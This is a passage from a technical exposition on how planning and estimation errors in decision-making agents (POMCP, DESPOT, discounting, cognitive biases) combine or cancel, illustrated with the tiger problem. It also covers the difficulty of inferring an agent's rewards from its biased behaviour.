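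| Tiger half the time, weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights | 5.75 | 17% | 95% |
| Tiger half the time, no weights | −45 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The biased method in the third row chooses best. Its estimates always lie between −100 and 10, like the real rewards. The unbiased method in the second row can value opening at 19.4 if no tiger appears in its ten samples, although opening never brings more than 10.

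The bias is large with very few samples. Two samples give an average estimate of −19.2 at a lead of two, as if the tiger had a 27% chance of being there instead of 3.0%. Lieder and colleagues use this kind of bias to explain why people overweight extreme events. If they are right, people can overweight a disaster they imagine and still underweight one they have to encounter by chance, as in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment.

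If the agent corrects only part of the skew, more samples won't remove the bias. Suppose the player takes the square root of each weight and divides by the sum of the roots. As it takes more samples at a lead of two, its value for opening will approach −6.5, the correct value for a lead of one, as if it had forgotten a growl.

### How POMCP samples

Planners for POMDPs can avoid strategy fusion by choosing one action for each history instead of one for each sampled state. Silver and Veness's planner, POMCP, does this by growing a tree of histories. For each simulation, it draws a state from its belief and plays the game forward. At histories already in the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

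$$\hat Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

Here Q̂ is the average total reward so far, N(h) is the number of simulations that have reached history *h*, and N(h, a) is the number that then took action *a*. The second term favours actions the planner has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new history, POMCP adds that history to the tree and finishes the simulation with a simple policy, often a random one. It then updates the averages for the actions it took.

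Random play makes early estimates of the value of listening too low. A player that chooses at random between listening and the two doors gets −45.5 on average, so listening first looks worth −46.5, which is worse than opening a door at even odds. This error shrinks as the tree grows and better choices replace the random ones. Silver and Veness prove that POMCP's values approach the correct ones given enough simulations, correct beliefs and a suitable *c*.

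The constant *c* determines how long an unlucky first simulation misleads the planner. Suppose the first simulated opening at a lead of three meets the tiger, and listening looks worth 8.58. A planner choosing only between these two actions tries opening again after about ten simulations when *c* is 110 and about 220 when *c* is 50. When *c* is 10, it would need more than 10⁵⁰ simulations, so the guarantee of eventually finding the right value is no practical help.

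POMCP can also lose rare states from its belief, which it stores as a collection of sampled states called particles. With 100 particles at a lead of three, there is a 58% chance that none of them has the tiger behind the quieter door. If the planner only keeps or discards existing particles, later growls cannot restore that possibility. Silver and Veness therefore suggest adding some randomly altered particles.

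Continuous observations cause another problem. If every growl had a different loudness, no two simulations would share a history after the first growl. Each branch would contain a single state, and the planner would choose the best action for that state as if it were visible. Sunberg and Kochenderfer showed in 2018 that a direct extension of POMCP to continuous observations can end up with QMDP's values. Their planners, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, instead limit the number of branches and keep several weighted states in each one.

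### How DESPOT samples

DESPOT, which Somani, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2013, draws a fixed set of scenarios before it plans. A scenario is a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines everything that happens by chance. The planner's tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in those scenarios. The planner then looks for the plan with the highest average reward across the set.

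With too few scenarios, the plan overfits to chance events in them. Suppose DESPOT draws two scenarios, one with the tiger on each side, and in both the first growl happens to come from the door without the tiger. The plan with the highest average is then to listen once and open the door the growl came from. This plan earns 9 in both scenarios but averages −84.5 in the real game.

DESPOT reduces this danger by subtracting a penalty for each decision the plan contains. The penalty favours simple plans that work in many scenarios, but if it is too large, it also rules out useful plans that respond to what the agent hears.

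The penalty can't help with an event that is missing from every scenario. At a lead of three, there is a 6% chance that even 500 scenarios include none with the tiger behind the quieter door. Luo and colleagues later added importance sampling to DESPOT so that it would sample rare but dangerous events more often.

### Reusing samples after changing an action

AGMCTS, a 2025 planner by Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, uses importance sampling for a different purpose, to help improve actions during the search. When actions vary continuously, as with how far to turn a steering wheel, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW have to try many separate actions to find a good one. AGMCTS instead estimates which small change to an action would raise its value, and makes that change.

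When AGMCTS changes a planned action, its earlier simulations still come from the old one. To avoid starting again, it reweights each simulated next state by the state's probability under the new action divided by its probability under the action that produced it. AGMCTS found better solutions than POMCPOW and PFT-DPW in most of the test problems for the same number of simulations, but this comparison doesn't account for the time each simulation takes.

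Lev-Yehudi and colleagues prove that full reweighting gives unbiased values for a given tree. To save time, their planner instead divides by the sum of the weights. This biases the values, and they haven't proved that the bias disappears with more simulations. The proof also takes the tree as given, while a real search runs more simulations on the branches that have done well so far, which can also bias the averages.

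## How the errors add up and offset one another

An agent can make several of these errors at once, and together they may do far more or far less harm than they do separately. Suppose a tiger player misjudges the accuracy of its hearing, which is 85%. It also multiplies rewards by 0.6 for each step of delay, although the true objective has no discounting. The table shows the lead at which it opens a door and what it actually earns per game, assuming it has to play.

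| Accuracy the player believes in | Without discounting | With a discount factor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Opens at four, earns 4.19 | Opens at three, earns 5.16 |
| 85% (correct) | Opens at three, earns 5.16 | Opens at two, earns 3.99 |
| 95% | Opens at two, earns 3.99 | Opens at one, earns −7.50 |

The player loses 1.17 if it only overrates its hearing, and the same amount if it only discounts. With both errors, it loses 12.66, because both make it open sooner, and opening at a lead of one is far worse than opening at a lead of two. If it only underrates its hearing, it loses 0.97. Adding discounting removes that loss, because underrating delays the opening by one growl and discounting brings it forward by one.

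### Adding up the worst cases

A limit on the total loss has to allow for the worst combination of errors. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, derive such limits for an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ, it can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. The agent chooses perfectly by its own standards, but its rewards or its predictions may be wrong by up to ε. The most it can lose is

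$$L_{\text{reward}}=\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{belief}}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Both formulas use the 2e argument again, this time for whole policies instead of single actions.

An error in the agent's reward estimates causes the same loss at every step. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 and another brings 0.98, but the agent thinks both bring 0.99. It may pick the second every time and lose 0.02 per step.

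An error in the predictions can do lasting damage. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step until an action fails, and nothing after that. One action never fails and another fails 2% of the time, but the agent believes that each fails 1% of the time. It may therefore pick the second every time, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it will then earn only about a third of what the first would have earned.

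| Error | Largest loss with γ = 0.9 (maximum value 10) | Largest loss with γ = 0.99 (maximum value 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Probabilities of the next observation wrong by up to 1 percentage point | 1.65 | 99.5 |

The limit for predictions grows so quickly because the world can depart from the course the agent expects at any step. With a 1% error at each step, the probability of a departure can reach 10% after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. Errors in random directions can also be harmful. In problems that Tětek and colleagues construct, random errors in the rewards still cause a loss of a quarter of the limit on average, and random errors in the predictions cause a loss of at least a sixteenth.

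For an agent that discounts too steeply, let γ be its own discount factor and γ\* the correct one. The largest loss is

$$L_{\text{discount}}=\frac{(1+\gamma_*)\,\gamma_*^{k-1}-1}{1-\gamma_*}+\gamma_*^{k-1}\,\frac{\gamma^{1-k}-1-\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad k=\left\lceil-\frac{1}{\log_2\gamma}\right\rceil$$

Here *k* is the number of steps, rounded up, that it takes for a reward's weight to fall by half. If the agent uses 0.9 when 0.99 is correct, *k* is 7 and the loss can reach 87.2 out of 100. In the worst case, one policy earns 1 per step for between six and seven steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing at first and 1 per step from then on. The agent considers them equally good, because at 0.9 those first steps carry half of all the weight. By the correct discounting, the first policy is worth about 6 and the second about 93. (The paper also prints a simpler approximation,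 but its exponent seems to lack a minus sign. As printed it gives 114, which is more than the agent could ever earn.)

Tětek and colleagues add these limits together. An agent that discounts at 0.9 instead of 0.99 and has both 1% errors could lose up to 0.2 + 1.65 + 87.2, or 89.0. But they measure the first two losses with the agent's own discount factor and the third with the correct one. Converting the first two to the correct factor makes them up to 1.77 times as large and raises the total to 90.5.

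These limits can be far above the real loss. At a lead of one, the tiger player that believes its hearing is 95% accurate expects the next growl to come from the same door with probability 90.5%, but the correct probability is 74.5%. For this error of 16 percentage points and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 11.8, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum value of 10. In the undiscounted game, the player loses 1.17 points through this mistake, while single rewards span a range of 110 points.

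### Why imperfect choice can get worse with time

So far, we have assumed that the agent chooses perfectly given its beliefs. Tětek and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses imperfectly and can replace its own policy. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues showed that a perfect maximizer loses nothing from this ability if it judges each replacement by its present goals.

Suppose instead that the agent accepts any plan whose total value at the start is within ε of the best. A loss that begins at step *t* counts for only γ^(t−1) as much at the start, so the agent may accept a plan that later loses

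$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the agent could plan to earn 1 per step for 66 steps and then switch to a policy that earns nothing forever. Valued from the start, this plan is less than 0.01 worse than the best one, which earns 1 per step forever and is worth 10. With γ at 0.99, the agent would have to earn 1 per step for 917 steps before switching, so heavier discounting lets it stop earning sooner.

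An agent that has imperfect knowledge but chooses perfectly avoids this deterioration because it rejects any replacement that looks worse by its own slightly wrong standards. Its later policies therefore stay within the same limits as its first one.

Whether the collapse matters depends on the true objective. The plan loses only 0.01 if later rewards really count for less, but it is disastrous if the designers introduced discounting only to make the calculation manageable. Tětek and colleagues stress that they describe a worst case, not what such agents will usually do. They also assume that the agent can change itself freely and that nobody corrects it.

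### Measuring the parts of a planner's regret

Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, take a single planner apart instead. It learns a model of the world as it acts. Let V\* be the value of the best policy in the real world and V^π the value of the policy the planner uses. A hat marks the same quantity calculated in the learned model. The planner's regret is then

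$$V^*-V^\pi=(V^*-\hat V^*)+(\hat V^*-\hat V^\pi)+(\hat V^\pi-V^\pi)$$

The first and last brackets are errors in the model. The middle one is what the planner loses, measured in its own model, and Tan and Xu divide it into three parts. The planner stores its belief as *J* sampled states, which represent the true belief imperfectly. It simulates *N* futures for each action, which adds noise. It also plans only *d* steps ahead with proper beliefs and then uses QMDP, which assumes the state will become visible.

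These errors were measured in a modified tiger problem. The game never ends, and the tiger has a 2.5% chance of changing doors each time the agent listens. When the agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed behind a random door. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the discount factor is 0.8.

| Source of error | What changed | Measured error | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stored as samples | 8 to 512 sampled states | 0.144 to 0.012 | Falls as J^(−0.59) |
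| Simulated futures | 4 to 512 simulations | 0.171 to 0.015 | Falls as N^(−0.50) |
| QMDP | 0 to 12 steps of planning | 0.314 to 0.022 | Falls by a fifth per step |
| Learned model | More rounds of play, T | Cumulative | Total grows as T^0.57 |

Tan and Xu needed 64 sampled states to bring the first error below 0.05, 64 simulations for the second and nine steps for the third. Getting below 0.025 took 128 states, 256 simulations and twelve steps. The first error is in a probability and the other two are in action values, so errors of the same size aren't necessarily equally harmful. Each test kept everything exact except the error being measured, so the results confirm how quickly each error shrinks but not how the errors combine.

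A large error in value may also do no harm in this game. The QMDP error of 0.314 would be about 35 points on the original scale, where the penalty for the tiger is 100. Yet QMDP scored 4.586, the same as the best possible policy.

QMDP did much worse in a second problem, where the agent has to give up a reward to gain information. Two actions each give a reward of 1 if they match a hidden context, but reveal nothing about it, while a third gives no reward but provides a clue. The agent never looked for the clue when it planned zero or one step ahead. With 256 simulations per action, it earned 6.37 when planning two steps ahead but only 5.69 when planning three, because the simulations had to cover many more branches. With 1,024 simulations and two steps, it earned 7.30, close to the best possible 7.45. A planner with a fixed simulation budget can therefore lose more from the extra sampling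 error than it gains by reducing its QMDP error.

Tan and Xu prove a limit on total regret, but only under strong assumptions. Whatever the agent does, each step must partly erase the influence of earlier states, and every observation must be possible in every state. Errors in belief then fade, so they add up over time instead of compounding as they can in Tětek and colleagues' worst case. The original tiger problem doesn't qualify, because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens. Even in the modified version, the theorem guarantees only that old errors in belief shrink by about 0.9% per step. It also doesn't cover planners such as POMCP, which choose what to simulate next based on their results so far.

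Of the six test problems that Tan and Xu list, only the modified tiger problem fully meets the assumptions. In one of the other five, an item is in one of 32 boxes and the agent then sees exactly which one. If the agent stores its belief as 64 sampled states, there is a 13% chance that none of them has the item in the right box. The usual sign of a poor set of samples is that a few carry nearly all the weight. But if the agent allows even a tiny chance that it saw the wrong box, samples that all miss the item get equal weights, so this sign doesn't appear.

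Neither analysis covers cognitive biases as such. For example, prospect theory's probability weights distort how an agent combines its rewards and beliefs, but don't change the rewards or beliefs themselves. The analyses also don't cover coordination failures. Two hunters who both choose hare have no regret by these measures, although both would do better by hunting stag together.

### Two biases that cancel

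Overrating its hearing makes a player open too early, and applying the 1992 probability weights to the final gamble makes it wait too long. These errors cancel in a player with both biases, so it plays perfectly.

| Player | Its value for opening at a lead of two | When it opens | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 6.68 | Lead of three | 5.16 |
| Believes its hearing is 95% accurate | 9.70 | Lead of two | 3.99 |
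| Uses probability weights | 0.28 | Lead of four | 4.19 |
| Both | 7.90 | Lead of three | 5.16 |

At a lead of two, the overconfident player puts the chance of the tiger at 0.28%, when it is really 3.0%. The weights then inflate that 0.28% to 1.7% and shrink the chance of the reward from 99.7% to 95.7%. Opening therefore seems worth 0.957 × 10 − 0.017 × 100, or about 7.90. That is still 1.22 too high, but the player values listening at 8.58, so it listens again. At a lead of three, it values opening at 9.70 and opens.

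### Shorter horizons as protection against a bad model

In the first row of the opening table, two more errors cancel because discounting stops the player from waiting too long. Looking only a few steps ahead can have the same effect, as it did for Cooper and Velasquez's simulated planners.

In 2015, Jiang and colleagues made a more general case for short planning horizons. When an agent has estimated its model from little data, planning far ahead gives it more chances to exploit the model's mistakes. They compared this to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data. A lower discount factor restricts the agent to simpler plans, so it can score higher on the true objective even though it plans for the wrong one.

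Tětek and colleagues' limits on the agent's loss show the same trade-off. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99, and the agent's rewards and predictions both have 1% errors. If it plans with 0.99, the limits add up to a loss of 101.5 out of a possible 100, so they guarantee nothing. If it plans with 0.96, its loss from discounting can reach 68.6, but its loss from the other errors is at most 16.7 after conversion to the correct factor, so it is certain to keep about 15 of the 100. Lowering the factor further, to 0.9, makes the guarantee worse.

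This is an improvement in the worst case, but the actual result depends on which way the model is wrong. In the opening table, a discount factor of 0.6 raises the earnings of the player that underrates its hearing by 0.97. It lowers the earnings of the player that overrates its hearing by 11.49, because that player was already opening too soon. A designer who doesn't know which way the model is wrong can't tell from the argument for short horizons alone whether shortening the horizon will help.

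### Biases that help agents cooperate

Biases can also offset a failure to coordinate. Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021), in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, combine prospect theory with level-k reasoning in the stag hunt. They find that optimism and planning ahead both increase coordination, although the behaviour is often suboptimal for the individual. They replace each probability *p* with a weight

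$$w(p)=e^{-\alpha(-\ln p)^{\delta}}$$

where a smaller α gives uncertain gains more weight. We can apply this to hunters who get 4 for a joint stag and 3 for a hare. Without a bias, a level-1 hunter, who expects the partner to toss a coin, chooses hare. With δ at 0.75, one of the values Ferreira and colleagues use, and α below about 0.38, the hunter gives the 50% chance a weight above 75%. Stag then seems worth more than 3, so the hunter chooses it. A level-2 hunter expects a partner who hunts stag and does the same, so both get 4. But against a partner who really does toss a coin, the optimist averages 2 instead of 3.

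Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people may be good at coordinating because they are biased in this way. Their evidence is a theoretical model, so it shows that such a bias could help people coordinate but not that it explains how they behave.

In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) studies learners whose estimates are unhelpful to begin with. Two Q-learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both defect, each learns a low value for cooperating, because a player who cooperates alone does badly. To escape mutual defection, both usually have to try cooperating at about the same time. If each experiments in 10% of rounds and then picks an action at random, both try cooperating together in only 1 round in 400.

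Compte lets each player add a fixed bonus to its estimate of the value of cooperating before it compares the actions. The bonus sometimes makes the player cooperate when defecting would have given it a higher payoff. But it makes long periods of mutual defection rarer and shorter, which can leave the player better off overall. When each player chooses the bonus that is best for itself, the pair can cooperate more than ordinary Q-learners do.

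The bonus has to be moderate, because an unbiased opponent learns to defect against a player who always cooperates. Compte notes that selfish choice could in principle favour a bias against cooperation, if the player could exploit the other without destroying the cooperation. The pattern he finds in the games he examined is therefore not a general rule.

The benefit also depends on whose rewards count. Compte applies the same method to two competing firms, whose biased learners mostly keep prices above the competitive level. The bias helps the firms cooperate at their customers' expense, so it is a gain only if the true objective excludes customers.

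Gans and Landry (2016), in *Procrastination in Teams*, describe a team that benefits from present bias. Two people have two periods to finish three identical tasks, and each can do at most one task per period. Suppose a task costs 0.3 in effort and each person receives 1 if the team finishes. Doing exactly three tasks gives the pair a total of 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. If both work in both periods, they do an unnecessary fourth task and get 0.8. If both put off working in the first period, they can't finish. Each person would like to do one task and have the other do two.

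The two partners on the project both have present bias but didn't expect it in themselves or in each other. When they discover their own, they may revise their other beliefs too. Someone who concludes that the partner must also be tempted to delay has a reason to start now, while someone who thinks the partner will anticipate the delay and make up for it has a reason to wait. Gans and Landry find that the partners complete the project with no wasted effort if and only if they revise these beliefs in different directions.

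### When correcting one error makes the choice worse

Suppose the best action is worth *g* more than its rival. One error changes the agent's estimate of this difference by e₁, and a second changes it by a further e₂. The agent chooses correctly if g + e₁ + e₂ is positive. Without the second error, it chooses wrongly if g + e₁ is negative. Correcting an error therefore makes the choice worse when the remaining error is large enough to reverse the choice by itself and the corrected error had offset enough of it to prevent that.

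For the tiger player at a lead of two, listening is actually worth 1.17 more than opening. Overconfidence about its hearing lowers this difference by 1.96, to −0.79, which would make the player open. The probability weights raise it by 1.47, to 0.68, so the player listens. Removing only the weights reduces the player's earnings from 5.16 to 3.99. Correcting only the overconfidence makes it wait for a lead of four and reduces its earnings to 4.19. Correcting both biases leaves its earnings at 5.16.

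In a group, correcting one member's error can hurt the others. Suppose two optimistic level-1 hunters both hunt stag and get 4 each. If one stops being optimistic but still expects the other to choose by coin toss, that hunter switches to hare and gets 3, while the partner gets nothing.

Leaving two offsetting errors alone is also risky, because a change in the world may remove one of them. Suppose the player with both biases moves to a house where growls are 95% accurate, as it already believes. The weights still make it wait for a lead of three when it should open at two, so it earns 6.65 per game instead of 7.49.

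A correction is safe for a single choice if the remaining errors are too small to change that choice. At a lead of two, listening is better by 1.17, so the choice cannot change if the remaining error in each action value is below 0.58, about half that gap.

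## Inferring the error from behaviour

Someone who wants to correct an agent's error, or to act for the agent without copying the error, has to know what the error is, but often can see only what the agent does. Suppose an observer watches a tiger player that always listens until it has heard two more growls from one door than from the other, and then opens the door with fewer growls. The best policy is to wait for a difference of three, so the player seems to be making a mistake, but at least three different kinds of player would behave this way.

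Three players respond to every sequence of growls in the same way, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching more games under the same rules. The first multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, although the true objective has no discounting. The second believes its hearing is 95% accurate when it is 85% accurate. The third makes no mistake, because each growl really lowers its reward by 2 instead of 1. At a lead of two, it correctly values opening at 6.68 and listening at 6.36. Any penalty between 1.75 and 7.82 per growl would lead to the same policy.

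The difference matters to a helper who takes over the game. If each growl lowers the score by 1, a helper who copies the player scores 3.99 per game instead of 5.16. If each growl lowers it by 2, a helper who corrects the supposed mistake by waiting for a lead of three scores 0.92 instead of 1.31.

An observer can tell the three players apart by changing the game. If the game runs ten times faster, the first player's discount factor rises to about 0.99 per growl, and it waits for a lead of three before opening a door. The other two still open at two, if the third player dislikes the growls themselves and not the time they take. The observer can also wait until a player is about to open a door at a lead of two, then unexpectedly offer to make the tiger harmless for a payment of 1. This insurance is worth 3.02 to a player with the correct belief, but only 0.28 to the player that overrates its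 hearing.

| Player | Original game | Game ten times faster | Buys the insurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 0.9 per step | Opens at two | Opens at three | Yes |
| Believes its hearing is 95% accurate | Opens at two | Opens at two | No |
| Loses 2 per growl | Opens at two | Opens at two | Yes |
| Loses only 30 if it meets the tiger | Opens at two | Opens at two | No |

The last row adds a player with accurate hearing that minds the tiger less. The insurance is worth only 0.91 to this player, so its choices match those of the overconfident player in every column. A bet on the tiger's position, scored in ordinary points, would distinguish the two players. But the observer can design this test only after thinking of the alternative explanation.

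### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this inference is impossible without assumptions about how the agent makes decisions. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases. Even an observer who knows the agent's policy π perfectly can only look for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

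Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one can choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. The observer therefore can't rule out any objective, including one in which the player wants to meet the tiger. Citing earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that this leaves a helper with no safe policy. Whatever the helper does, there is a possible reward function under which the helper's regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

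Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π. In one, the tiger player wants nothing and just follows the rule of opening at two. In another, it gets a reward of 1 whenever it follows the rule, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In a third, it loses 1 whenever it follows the rule, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

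Even a sensible explanation has an absurd twin. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a player that tries to avoid the tiger from one that wants to meet it and always chooses the worst way to do it.

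The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign. They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the exact strength of every bias. Their result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

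More data of the same kind doesn't help. The follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories with identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever happens. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies their odds by 1.

The tests with the faster game and the insurance worked because each player had a fixed rule for new situations. If the observer puts no limits on what the planner can be, then for any reward function, some planner will fit the results of every test.

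### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. But people don't share them completely. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

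An observer could also ask the player where it thinks the tiger is and how confident it is. The answer can distinguish overconfidence from a dislike of listening, but only if the observer assumes that the player answers honestly and knows its own belief. Answering is also behaviour, so the impossibility result applies to it too.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, look for weak assumptions that still let a program learn the bias from data. They first assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption alone still allows the explanation with both signs reversed, so they also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the agent wants in some tasks. For example, if we know that a tiger player wants only money and loses one coin per growl, opening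 at a lead of two must be an error. We can then look for the same error in games where we don't know the player's objective.

The experiments used 12 simulated agents in small grid worlds with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six were a perfect planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two agents that overestimated or underestimated how predictable their moves were. The other six were noisy versions of these, which chose actions by the softmax rule. A neural network that imitated planning learned from 8,000 examples of an agent's behaviour. The score is the reward earned by acting optimally on the inferred objective, as a percentage of the maximum.

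| Method | Average over 12 agents | Perfect agent | Noisy version of the perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is perfect | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assume the agent is noisy but unbiased | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
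| The same, without that starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Use an exact planner instead of the network, with no learning of biases | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming a fixed model. Without the near-optimal starting point, however, the score was 2.6% for every agent, which suggests that the behaviour had hardly any influence on the inferred rewards. The starting point supplied the assumption that the agent was roughly competent. (A network with a random start may also just have been hard to train.)

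Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecision lowered performance more than learning the bias raised it. Their results support this for the six agents without noise, where the exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9%. But the exact planner did so badly with some of the noisy agents that its overall average was below that of both successful learning methods.

### What mistakes can reveal

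If the observer does know the agent's bias, the bias can make the objective easier to infer. A perfect tiger player opens at a lead of three whether the penalty per growl is 0.5, 1 or 1.5, so an observer can't infer which penalty is right from its behaviour. A noisy player might instead follow the softmax rule with β = 1 and calculate its action values as if it will play perfectly afterwards. At a lead of two, this player opens in 13% of cases if the penalty is 0.5, 24% if it is 1 and 40% if it is 1.5. An observer who knows the rule can work out the penalty from how often the player makes this mistake.

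Chan and colleagues tested this idea with the agents they had built by altering the Bellman equation. They generated 20 random worlds with ten states each and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the agent's exact bias and used Bayes' rule to infer the rewards from 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. For every bias except prospect bias, the observer learned more from biased behaviour than from perfect behaviour for at least one strength of the bias, given enough steps. It learned the most from strongly optimistic agents. These results are for the best setting of each bias, and many other settings revealed less.

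In a driving simulation, drivers differed in how far ahead they planned. The observer began with a 25% probability on each of four possible reward functions. Its probability on the true one (a geometric average) rose to about 50% for a driver that planned three steps ahead and to 44% for five steps, but stayed at 25% for seven. The driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much it cared about speed. The more short-sighted drivers also merged if they cared little about speed, but otherwise they left the road to overtake.

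Chan and colleagues prove that in some worlds a perfect agent behaves identically under every reward function, while a biased agent behaves differently under each. An agent that follows the softmax rule can show this effect even in a single choice between two actions, because how often it takes each action depends on how much their rewards differ, while a perfect agent's choice reveals only which action is better.

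The observer gains from these mistakes, but the agent earns less by making them. The gain depends on the observer having the right model of the bias.

### When the observer assumes the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues also had the observer treat every agent as noisy but unbiased. The inferences were often worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent went to a small reward because a larger one was beyond its planning horizon. The observer concluded that the small reward was nearly as valuable as the large one.

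An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did less harm than assuming the agent had no bias.

Adjusting only the assumed amount of noise can also help. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports, from simulations and a study with people, that overestimating people's rationality can severely damage the inferred rewards. Fitting the softmax parameter β to data improved the results even when people had systematic biases. In the tiger game, for example, an observer who assumes that a noisy player is perfect and sees it open at a lead of two will conclude that the penalty for a growl is at least 1.75, although it may be only 1.

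A systematic bias has a similar effect. Suppose a softmax player with β = 1 overrates its hearing, and the observer knows about the noise but not the overconfidence. The observer estimates the penalty per growl from how often the player opens at a lead of two.

| Accuracy the player believes in | How often it opens at a lead of two | Cost per growl the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (correct) | 24% | 1.00 |
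| 87% | 36% | 1.37 |
| 95% | 69% | 2.36 |

A helper who acts on an inferred cost of 1.37 still waits for a lead of three and loses nothing, but one who acts on an inferred cost of 2.36 opens at a lead of two and repeats the player's mistake. People can make this error about themselves, like the smokers in Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack's model who mistake their impatience for enjoyment.

### How sensitive the inference is

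In the table, a small error in the observer's model leads to a moderate error in the inferred cost. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether this is true in general in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the model gives the person's actions the right probabilities and grows as the model's probabilities get further from the right ones.

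In the worst case, a very small error in the observer's model of a person can ruin the inference. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers bring more reward. The person behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, except that when θ is close to 0, so that low numbers are better, the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the observer's model is negligible. But if the observer sees the person choose 1, it infers that θ is close to 1, which is almost as wrong as possible.

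Hong and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any data set when actions are continuous. They consider such a case unlikely in practice, because their construction places the person's quirks at exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

Their positive result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a concave function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least *c*. If θ\* is the true parameter, θ̃ the inferred one and D the average KL divergence at the true parameter, they claim that on average

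$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2D}{c}$$

The published proof drops a term that can be negative, but the limit can still be proved for unlimited data. The observer chooses θ̃ to minimize the model's log loss, which is the average of −log of the probability it gives to the person's actions. The person's true policy has the lowest possible log loss, and the observer's model with θ\* exceeds it by exactly D. Moving from θ̃ to θ\* therefore raises the loss by at most D, and because of the curvature, it raises the loss by at least *c*/2 times the squared distance between them. Combining these two bounds gives the formula.

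The curvature condition can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a small grid world in which going up is best when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore has two peaks as the parameter varies, so its logarithm isn't concave.

They also derive limits on D for particular biases, but these can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98 that the observer takes to be 0.97, their formula allows D to be as high as 500. A model that chose among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

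The experiments were more encouraging, because small errors in the model of human behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world works in three grid worlds. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated false beliefs and players who were still learning.

They then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the observer's model moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. But the researchers moved the model by blending in more and more of the correct answer. Someone who didn't know that answer might improve a model in one respect while making it worse in another. The experiments also inferred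 a single number, and the theory assumes that unlimited data would identify the true reward, so it leaves out the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Which errors in the model do no harm

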